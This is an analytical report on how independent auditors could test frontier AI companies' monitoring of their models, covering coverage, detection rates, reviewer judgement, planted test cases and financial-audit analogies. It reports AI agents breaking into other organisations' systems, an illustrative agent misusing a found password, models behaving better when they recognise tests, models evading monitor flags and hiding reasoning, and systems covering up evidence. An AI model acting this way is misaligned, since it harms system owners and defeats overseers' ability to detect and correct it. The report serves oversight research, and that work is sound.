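# Auditing the monitoring of frontier AI models: who should do it, and against which standards

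## What does it mean to audit a frontier AI company's monitoring?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, monitor those models in training and in use. They log what the models do and search the logs for signs of trouble, using both automated and human review. An audit of monitoring is an independent examination of whether the monitoring works. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Such audits became a practical matter on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company is to have an outsider check whether its monitoring works.

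### The Accord and its timetable

Sundar Pichai signed the agreement for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The agreement takes its name from Trump's executive order of the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

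The text fills a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its central part, in which the companies commit themselves to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what it should) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into systems.
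2. An internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes what does not.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and see that the faults get fixed.

The words about hacking follow several recent incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents gave outsiders a pressing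 reason to ask whether the companies would notice another one in time.

No court can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's law firm summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), treats the Accord as a move in the opposite direction. The signatories acknowledged that their commitments might one day become law.

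They left open who the outsider should be. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had begun on the same job in January, when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier models and works on standards for them, as Fortune (2026) reported. A later opinion piece, by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, appeared under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.)

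On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, which the White House then announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement carried in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

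Oddly, this timetable requires a company to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor might check against. The job description has also changed. In September the outsider was to assess whether the monitoring works, but in December the White House described an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor who does the monitoring can't give an independent opinion on it. The change may just be loose drafting, but a company that followed the December wording literally could end up with more monitoring but no audit.

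OpenAI has named four outside firms, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The article quotes OpenAI as linking their work to the Accord. METR will run one assessment of alignment and one of monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success). In the passages ITPro quotes, OpenAI refers to assessors and evaluators but never to an auditor. The September phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows for that, but the December announcement mentions only an auditor.

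### One run, from log to response

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to find out why a nightly software test keeps failing. The agent works for forty minutes, opening files, running commands and writing notes to itself between steps. Halfway through, it finds a password that another team left in a configuration file. It uses the password to log in to a server unrelated to the task and changes a setting there, and the test passes.

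While this happens, software around the model logs the engineer's request, the model's text, and each command and its result, along with the time and the account in use. The stored record of the run is called the transcript. Later steps can't use anything the transcript leaves out, so coverage, the share of a model's activity that the monitoring records and reviews, matters a great deal. If the agent started a second program on that server, and the log holds only the commands that passed through the agent's own tools, the transcript shows the login but not what the program did afterwards.

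The next component is the monitor, the automated system that goes through transcripts and flags suspicious ones. It can be a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever an agent uses a password that nobody issued to it. Often it is an AI model that follows written instructions on what to look for and gives each transcript a score, say from 0 to 100. The company picks a threshold and flags every transcript that scores above it. A lower threshold raises the detection rate, which is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. It also raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, and somebody has to read those. With 100,000 harmless transcripts a day and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, reviewers receive about a hundred false alarms a day.

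Timing also matters, because a monitor can block the login if it checks each command before the computer runs it, but can only report the login if it reviews the finished transcript an hour later.

A human reviewer then reads the flagged transcript and decides whether the agent did anything wrong. This can be hard because the transcript may not contain the answer. For example, the engineer's team might share that server and not mind what the agent did, but the reviewer would have to ask to find out. The reviewer then either closes the flag as a false alarm or passes it on to people with the authority to act.

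Those people stop the agent if it is still running, change the password, check the server for damage and tell its owner, which in a worse case is another company. The slower work that follows is searching older transcripts for the same pattern, fixing the agent's permissions and perhaps changing the model's training. Each step leaves records that an outsider could later examine. Apollo Research, for example, is to receive flagged behaviours and records of interventions from OpenAI, according to ITPro.

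A company may report no incident for very different reasons. The agent may never have touched the password. Or it may have done so, but the log had a gap, the monitor scored the login at only 12, or a tired reviewer closed the flag in thirty seconds. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without looking inside the company.

### Training, internal deployment and public use

A company may watch its models well in one setting and badly in another, because the obstacles differ.

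During training, there can be millions of runs, all in test environments that the company has built. Reviewers look for models that cheat on their tasks or reach beyond the environment. The company owns all the records, so the main limits on logging are cost and storage. It has to be careful about how it uses the monitor's flags, because a model that is penalised for every flag may learn to avoid the flags and keep the behaviour.

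Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. The agent with the stray password is an example. Such agents may hold real credentials and edit real code, conceivably including the monitoring system's code. The users are employees, who are far fewer than the public, so the company could in principle review nearly everything they do with the models, though it may not want to read its own researchers' working sessions.

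When the public can use a model, the people who give it instructions become a second source of harm. Customers also have privacy rights and contracts that limit what the company may store and who may read it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model on their own hardware, and the company gets no logs of that use.

The Accord's controls apply "during training and deployment". A company and its auditor could disagree about whether "deployment" includes the company's internal use of unreleased models. METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring focused on one training run, so on its own it would leave the other two settings unexamined.

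### The parts of an audit

Auditors in most fields work with the same seven elements. The table sets them beside the Accord's commitment to an external check.

| Element | What it is | In the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | Runs the monitoring and answers for it | Each signatory, for its own models |
| Auditor | Examines the evidence and draws the conclusion, independently of the company | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no stated qualifications |
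| Readers | Rely on the conclusion | The board committee receives the reports; customers and the public are to gain confidence |
| Subject | What the auditor examines | "Controls, monitoring, and detection" |
| Criteria | The standard, rule or claim against which the auditor judges | "Operating as intended" |
| Evidence | Transcripts, flags, test results, source code, interviews | Left open |
| Conclusion | The auditor's reported judgement, and how much confidence it carries | Left open |

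An audit of monitoring covers more than how a company searches transcripts. The companies promised to monitor "capabilities" as well as alignment, and a company learns what a model can do mainly by testing it. The word "controls" could cover anything from a locked-down test environment to a rule about who may approve a release. An auditor and a company would need to agree on a list of what to audit before starting.

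The Accord's criteria are unclear because they don't settle whose intention the word "intended" refers to. On a narrow reading, it is the company's, as written in its own design documents. A monitor built only to catch stolen passwords would then be operating as intended if it caught them, even while an agent copied the customer database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a commercial firm writing for institutions that deploy AI, says assurance should cover whether controls are "suitably designed" and also, where relevant, whether they are "operating effectively". Checking the design would reveal that the password monitor covers too little. The Accord's phrase, taken alone, seems to cover only whether controls operate effectively.

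The companies did state part of what they intend the controls to do, which is to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could use that as the criterion and fail any monitoring that lets such access through, regardless of what is in the design documents. This is the better reading of the Accord's purpose, but it still leaves the auditor without a pass mark, because no monitor catches everything and the signatories have not said how many misses are acceptable.

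The first arrangements give outside assessors much more evidence than the text of the Accord requires. The access that OpenAI describes varies with each assessment and can include model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training), source code, training and evaluation data, the monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. With this access, an outsider could tell whether a week with few log entries had little to record or was missing records.

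### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming, internal audit and certification

People in the field use these words loosely, and the differences affect what a reader may conclude.

An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, and it does not require agreed criteria. An evaluator might stage a hundred runs in which an agent misuses a password and report that the monitor flagged 55. That result is useful by itself, and it becomes part of an audit if someone has set beforehand how many the monitor should flag. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for failures, for instance by coaxing an agent into hiding its login from the monitor. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one is little evidence that the monitor is sound, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

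Apollo Research, in an older framework for AI auditing, deliberately used "auditing" to mean more than checking compliance with set rules, because it considered AI safety too young a science for compliance audits to be appropriate yet in many areas. This is a serious objection to demanding audits in the strict sense, because without an accepted standard the auditor must either invent one or certify conformity with something arbitrary. But an auditor can also use the company's own claims as criteria. If a company says "we review every internal agent run within a day", an auditor can already check whether that is true. The drawback of this approach is that the company chooses how much to claim.

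Internal audit uses much the same methods on behalf of the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes logging, monitoring and incident response among the matters an internal audit team could examine. The team may be made up of employees, a mixture of employees and outside specialists, or only staff from an external provider. Whether an outside firm's audit counts as external therefore depends on whom the firm is working for and who can rely on its report.

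Large organisations often separate these roles further. In the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's scheme, the owner of an AI system tests its own controls, a function separate from development and operation challenges those tests, and internal audit examines whether the whole arrangement is sound. The scheme adds qualified external assurance to these internal checks. In the example of the agent with the password, the team that runs the monitor would measure the monitor's detection rate, a risk team would challenge the choice of threshold, and the internal auditors would check that this challenge took place and changed something. The Accord gives most of this work to one internal team, which must both check the controls and ensure that the company fixes the faults. That team may end up assessing its own repairs, which leaves more for the external auditor to check.

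In certification, a body confirms that a company, product or process meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. The result is easy for a customer to use because it is yes or no, but it also leaves out the most information. If the standard for a management process requires only that a company have a monitor and review it once a year, the company can deserve its certificate even if the monitor misses half of what it should catch.

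The same difficulty affects any clean audit report. Suppose an auditor announces that it found no problem with a company's monitoring. The auditor may have drawn 200 flagged transcripts from the company's public chatbot and checked whether a reviewer had dealt with each within 24 hours, as company policy requires. If all 200 passed, the announcement is accurate. But the sample included only transcripts that the monitor had flagged, so it provides no information about harmful runs that the monitor missed. The audit also covered only the chatbot, so it excluded the agent that got onto another team's server.

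Suppose the auditor's criterion were instead that the monitor must flag at least 90 of 100 staged runs in which an internal agent misuses a password. The company in the earlier example, whose monitor flagged 55, would fail badly, even though its monitoring is the same in both reports.

The scope of an audit also needs to specify which version of the monitoring the auditor examined and over which weeks. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's proposals, warns against treating a model with one particular system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's request) as representative of the deployed system. The article notes that the company may later change the prompt, and the audit then describes something customers no longer use. In monitoring, a new threshold or a replacement monitor model has the same effect.

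## What would an auditor test, and how much can the tests show?

A company learns of a harmful run in time only if every stage of its monitoring works, from the log through the monitor and the reviewers to the response. An auditor can test each stage separately and the whole chain together.

Two studies describe the evidence an auditor would need. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems and records that outsiders working inside a company could examine.

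### Evidence for each stage

To test coverage, an auditor would start with the company's own figure and find out what the company counted. A claim to monitor 99.9% of agent traffic may refer only to the main coding tool, while agents running in other programs go unmonitored. The auditor therefore needs a separate count of everything the agents did, for example from the servers that run the models, to compare with the number of transcripts that reached the monitor. Charnock and colleagues also suggest sending test traffic through the live system to see whether it reaches the monitor, and reading the rules that decide which runs go to a strong monitor and which to a cheaper, weaker one. The most capable monitors cost too much to run on everything, so a company may count a run as monitored when only a weak model has checked it.

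A high average can hide a gap in coverage. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, later estimated that only 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's figure and METR's estimate may cover different traffic and different dates. Still, the width of METR's range suggests that coverage is hard to measure precisely, even with deep access to a company's systems.

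To measure the detection rate, an auditor needs transcripts known to be harmful. Real ones are scarce, so OpenAI and Anthropic construct what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. The company runs the monitor on them and counts how many it flags. The auditor would ask for the transcripts, the monitor's score on each, the threshold, and separate results for each kind of harm. Suppose a monitor catches 49 of 50 transcripts in which an agent misuses a password, but only 5 of 10 in which an agent sabotages research. Its overall detection rate is 90%, even though it misses half of the sabotage.

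OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI gives this result little weight, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because there are plenty of flags to examine. The auditor rereads a random sample of them, estimates the total number of false flags, and divides that by the number of harmless transcripts. The test is failed if the monitor produces more flags than the staff can read, or if the company has raised the threshold until the staff can keep up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of these after automated filtering and AI-written summaries.

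The public knows less about reviewers' judgement than about any other stage. An auditor could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue and count how many they escalate. It could also have a second person reread closed flags without seeing the original decision. A reviewer fails by closing a genuine case as a false alarm, perhaps because the summary left out the important command. According to Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, nobody has published a test of the human reviewers comparable to the tests of the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summaries and human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

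To test how a company responds to flags, an auditor needs a record of what people did and when. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later. The company did not stop the run until two and a half hours after that, so an auditor who checked only how quickly reviews begin would have missed most of the delay.

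A company can respond quickly and still fix very little, for example if it stops an agent within a minute but leaves the next agent with the same password. An auditor should follow some past incidents to the end and check that the repairs are still in place. The auditor should also find out what happens when flags arrive faster than usual. At 50 reviews a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency.

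### What the whole chain catches

Take a company that covers 95% of its agents' harmful runs, with a monitor that flags 90% of the harmful runs it sees and reviewers who recognise 80% of the genuine cases among the flags. The share of harmful runs that the company catches is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

or about 68%. Each figure looks respectable by itself, yet the company misses nearly a third of the harm. The calculation also helps to decide what to improve. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 90 to 99% would bring the total to 75%, while raising the reviewers' rate from 80 to 95% would bring it to 81%. In this example the company would gain more from better reviewing, which is the part that companies have tested least.

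The multiplication works only if each percentage describes the harmful runs that reach that stage. A monitor that covers 95% of all activity may cover less than 95% of harmful runs. If half of all harmful runs happened in the uncovered 5% of activity, the chain would catch only 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 36% of harmful runs. This could happen if a new internal tool gave agents unusual permissions before anyone had connected it to the monitor.

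But an agent that misbehaves repeatedly gives the company several chances to notice. If each of three harmful runs had an independent 68% chance of being discovered, the company would catch at least one about 97% of the time, though I would not rely on the chances being independent.

 A monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage will probably miss it the third time as well.

Real chains can also have more stages. If an automated filter between the monitor and the reviewers discarded 30% of the genuine flags, the 68% would fall to 48%. GovAI criticises Anthropic's published figures because they give the rate at which its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person, so outsiders can't work out the overall rate. GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

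GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the results mean little otherwise. With these figures, a reader could do the multiplication above for a real company.

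Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the overall result directly by planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This method needs no assumption about how the stages interact, and it includes activity that no monitor covers. But an auditor couldn't tell from a single miss rate which stage to repair, and so would want the separate figures for each stage too.

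The share of reviewers' work spent on false alarms depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts, of which 20 are harmful, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 18 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are false. An audit report should make clear whether it gives the percentage of harmless transcripts that are flagged or the percentage of flags that are false.

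Reading every flag takes about 85 hours at five minutes each. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewers, because one who closed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time. The auditor should instead measure how many of the 18 genuine cases they recognise. If they recognise 80%, they would catch about 14.

### What a clean random sample can show

An auditor could read a random sample of transcripts instead of relying on the monitor. If the sample contains nothing harmful, the auditor would still need to estimate how common harm could be across all transcripts.

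Let *p* be the share of transcripts that are harmful. The chance that one random transcript is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

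*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who finds no harmful transcripts in a sample of 3,000 can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful. In the example above, however, 20 in a million were harmful, or 1 in 50,000. To support a bound that low, the auditor would need to find no harmful transcripts in a sample of about 150,000.

| Size of clean sample | Harmful share is probably below | Chance that a sample this size includes any harmful transcript, if 1 in 50,000 is harmful |
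|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 95% |

An auditor who read 3,000 of that company's transcripts would therefore have a 94% chance of finding none of the 20 harmful ones in the million. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every harmful transcript in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the sample needed rises from 150,000 transcripts to 187,500. Financial auditors also use samples, but they are rarely looking for something this scarce.

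Sampling works much better for common misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* draws on 8,600 real transcripts. It reports severe "overselling", in which an agent makes misleading claims about its success, in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 sessions would contain about 54 cases, enough for a useful estimate.

The auditor can also focus on transcripts where harm is more likely or would be more serious, such as those from runs with access to model weights or those that scored just below the monitor's threshold. This makes better use of reading time, but a clean result then applies only to the group sampled.

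### Planted test cases

Because real harm is rare, most evidence about detection has to come from planted test cases. Other fields routinely use them. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' X-ray feeds to measure how often the officers spot them, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know, as Pistillo and colleagues describe.

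Suppose an auditor plants 60 harmful transcripts and the monitor catches 57. The measured detection rate is 95%, but with so few cases the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 86 to 99%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the monitor would catch 57 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, it would catch 57 or fewer equally rarely. If the monitor caught all 60, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. With 570 catches out of 600, the interval would narrow to roughly 93 to 97%.

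A larger problem is that the result applies only to the kinds of harm that the auditor planted, and more cases of the same kinds don't fix this. Testing a monitor on sixty versions of password theft shows almost nothing about whether it would catch sabotaged research. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies a related problem, that the measured miss rate can depend on which behaviours the tester chooses. Before deployment, nobody has examples of the harm that a particular agent will actually do.

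A monitor will score well on transcripts that the company has adjusted it to catch, so an auditor should also bring new cases, keep them secret until the test, and cover several kinds of harm, including subtle ones. Reviewers should not know when to expect them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably still overstate detection in practice, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

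Past incidents are a useful supplement because they are realistic. Anthropic reports that a scan found the four known incidents in which its models entered other organisations' systems, and no others of similar severity. This is a sensible check, but the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, because a scan with that rate would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four incidents also arose in tests from the same outside partner, so the next one may look quite different.

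### METR's recommended assessment

METR has published a broader method for assessing the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It has three parts:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
- Control: whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
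- AI research and development: how much automation is speeding up the growth of the developer's capabilities.

The control analysis is the closest to an audit of monitoring, and it would use the detection figures above. The alignment analysis affects how much those figures matter, because a chain that misses a third of harmful runs is more worrying if the models often attempt harm than if they almost never do. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR would investigate an incident by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

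The pace of development matters because a detection rate applies only to the agent and monitor that were tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect it. Detection varied with the relative strength of the two models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already set a goal of finding general laws for how well monitors perform. Until such laws exist, an auditor can't assume that a monitor tested on one agent will do equally well on the next, more capable one.

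METR's method requires much more access than a public chatbot provides. For its pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### When a model recognises the test

Some tests depend on how an agent behaves, and a model that recognises such a test can behave well until it ends. METR reports that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better when they do. It links to an analysis arguing that this seriously undermined the alignment results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

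An agent that notices it is being tested may change its behaviour, which affects some audit tests more than others. If the auditor gives the monitor a finished transcript, the agent can no longer change what it did, so the test can still measure detection. If the auditor gives a live agent a chance to misuse a password and the agent declines, it may have declined only because it noticed the test, so a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

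According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, a clean alignment assessment is reassuring only if the tests would reliably have caught a misaligned model. One way to check is to run the tests on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers trained such a model in 2026, and that standard alignment evaluations did not distinguish it from the company's production models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

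The tests still have value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, but that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Both can be true, since the evidence about today's models comes from many sources and may not apply to later models.

METR is exploring several ways to deal with models recognising when they are being tested. Testers could build much more realistic simulations, though METR is unsure whether this is feasible. They could look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning or internal activity. Companies could also track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

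Written reasoning also helps monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's research, access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average detection rate from 52% to 80%. With the same coverage and reviewers as in the earlier example, the whole chain would catch about 61% of harmful runs with the reasoning and about 40% without it.

That benefit disappears if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing. Training can cause this if rewards depend on the reasoning, much as penalizing a model for being flagged can teach it to avoid the flags. Charnock and colleagues describe a technical error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes. They also report that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 and is substantially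 better at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning.

An auditor should measure detection with and without access to the model's reasoning. A large gap means that the monitoring depends on the reasoning, which a change in training could take away. The auditor should also check the training records for any reward that depended on the reasoning.

### A good design and a working control

These tests can show that monitoring worked on the day of the test, but not that it worked throughout the year. A control can be suitably designed and still not operate effectively, so the auditor also needs evidence that it ran as described, week after week.

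Suppose a monitor catches 57 of 60 planted cases on 1 March, and in April an engineer accidentally disconnects it for nine days. The March result is correct, and the design may be excellent, but the agents ran unmonitored during that time. To find the gap, an auditor would need daily counts of the transcripts that reached the monitor, a history of changes to its settings, and planted cases spread over the whole period. The auditor should also break down the results by month. If the auditor planted ten cases a month for six months and the monitor missed only the ten in April, its average catch rate would still be 83%.

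An audit's findings can go out of date quickly because monitoring systems change often. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason, and report that Anthropic has said it occasionally updates its filters without evaluating how many genuine cases the new version loses. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI later said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but that the assessors had not verified this. Their findings therefore don't show how well the later system worked.

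Evidence about a whole period comes mostly from logs, so the auditor also has to establish that nobody, including the agents, could alter them. METR's *Updates* warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It also recommends that companies treat the tools for observing these systems as security-critical. An auditor might ask for a copy of the logs stored on a system the agents can't write to, and compare it with the records the reviewers used.

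## How does auditing model monitoring differ from auditing accounts?

Financial auditors also judge a company mostly from records the company produced, and they have had well over a century to develop methods for doing so. Many of those methods carry over to auditing AI monitoring, but some depend on features of accounts that transcripts lack.

### How a financial audit works

When a pump maker reports that its customers owe it $40 million, its managers are making several claims, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, sorts assertions into five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence. Here the managers claim that the debts exist, the figure includes all of them, the amount is realistic, the company has the right to the money, and the accounts describe the debts properly.

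The auditor judges these claims against accounting rules, called US GAAP in the United States and IFRS in much of the rest of the world. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses this as his standard example of an audit because the criteria exist before the auditor arrives. If the pumps leave the warehouse on 2 January, for instance, the rules usually put the sale in the new year, and the company can't choose to record it in December instead.

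Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that could reasonably change an investor's decision. To set a threshold, they often start with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. If the pump company's pre-tax profit is $50 million, the threshold is $2.5 million. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each balance, because errors in several balances can add up. Suppose the limit for the $40 million that customers owe is $2 million, or 5%. An error of only $200,000 may still be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

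To check the balance, the auditor can treat it as 40 million separate dollars, pick 60 of them at equal intervals, and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. Larger invoices are more likely to be selected, and any invoice above about $667,000 is certain to be.

For each invoice, the auditor writes to the customer and asks how much it owes. The auditor also asks the company's bank how much cash the company has there. The replies go straight to the auditor, so the company can't alter them. If a customer doesn't answer, the auditor looks for a delivery note and a later payment.

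An auditor can't find a sale that the company never recorded by sampling invoices. Instead, the auditor starts from the shipping records and looks for the matching invoices. An auditor of model monitoring does the same when they count agents' activity on the servers and then look for the matching transcripts.

A financial audit ends with the auditor's opinion. A clean opinion states that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. The auditor can also say that the accounts are fair apart from a specific problem, that they are not fair, or that there was too little evidence to tell. This last possibility matters for AI because the company controls access to almost everything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want AI auditors to follow financial practice and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good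 reason.

### The audit of internal control

Accounts can be correct even when a company has only weak checks against errors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers of listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting. Internal control here means the checks that keep errors out of the accounts, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. At larger companies, the auditor must also give a separate opinion on these controls.

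Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor can't call a company's controls effective if they have even one material weakness. A material weakness is a gap that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or catch a material error in time. A material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material error.

An audit of monitoring needs this kind of test because an AI company with no known incidents may just have been lucky. The auditor would ask whether there is a reasonable possibility that an agent could do serious harm without the company catching it in time.

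Auditors of monitoring can also use the method of financial auditors, who begin with the accounts, ask what could go wrong, find the control that ought to catch it, and test that control. An auditor of monitoring would begin with a harm, such as an agent copying the model's weights, and ask which monitor would detect it. Starting from the company's list of monitors would make it easy to overlook a harm that no monitor covers. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider whether executives can override the controls. At an AI company, that could mean a senior researcher exempting an urgent project from monitoring.

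An auditor may use tests that the company's own staff have run only if those staff are objective, and must do more of the work personally when the control is riskier. This would limit how far an auditor could rely on the Accord's internal team, which may be assessing its own repairs.

South Korean auditors also report separately on accounts and controls, and their findings suggest how often companies miss their own weaknesses. According to *상장사 재무제표·내부회계 비적정 동반 감소…내부회계 6년 이래 최저* (김, 2026), 53 of 2,485 listed companies failed to get a clean opinion on their 2025 accounts, and 70 failed to get one on their controls. Managers had judged the controls inadequate in only 20% of those 70 cases, up from 8% a year earlier. In the other cases, managers may have missed the problems, or known of some and preferred not to report them, and either is a reason to want an outside opinion.

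Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls as they stood at the end of the year. This is a weakness for auditing model monitoring, because a monitor that an engineer disconnected for nine days in April could be working perfectly by December.

SOC 2 reports are better in this respect. Companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers, commission these reports to reassure their customers. An independent accountant examines controls over security and, if the company wishes, over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures the accountant found. The subject is also closer to model monitoring, since logs, access rights and incident response matter more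 in a SOC 2 examination than in an audit of accounts.

In a SOC 2 audit, the provider chooses its own controls to meet fairly general criteria, so an AI company could pass by presenting a narrow set of monitors. A better model for auditing monitoring would combine Sarbanes-Oxley's search for material weaknesses with SOC 2's coverage of a whole period.

### Sixty invoices or three million transcripts

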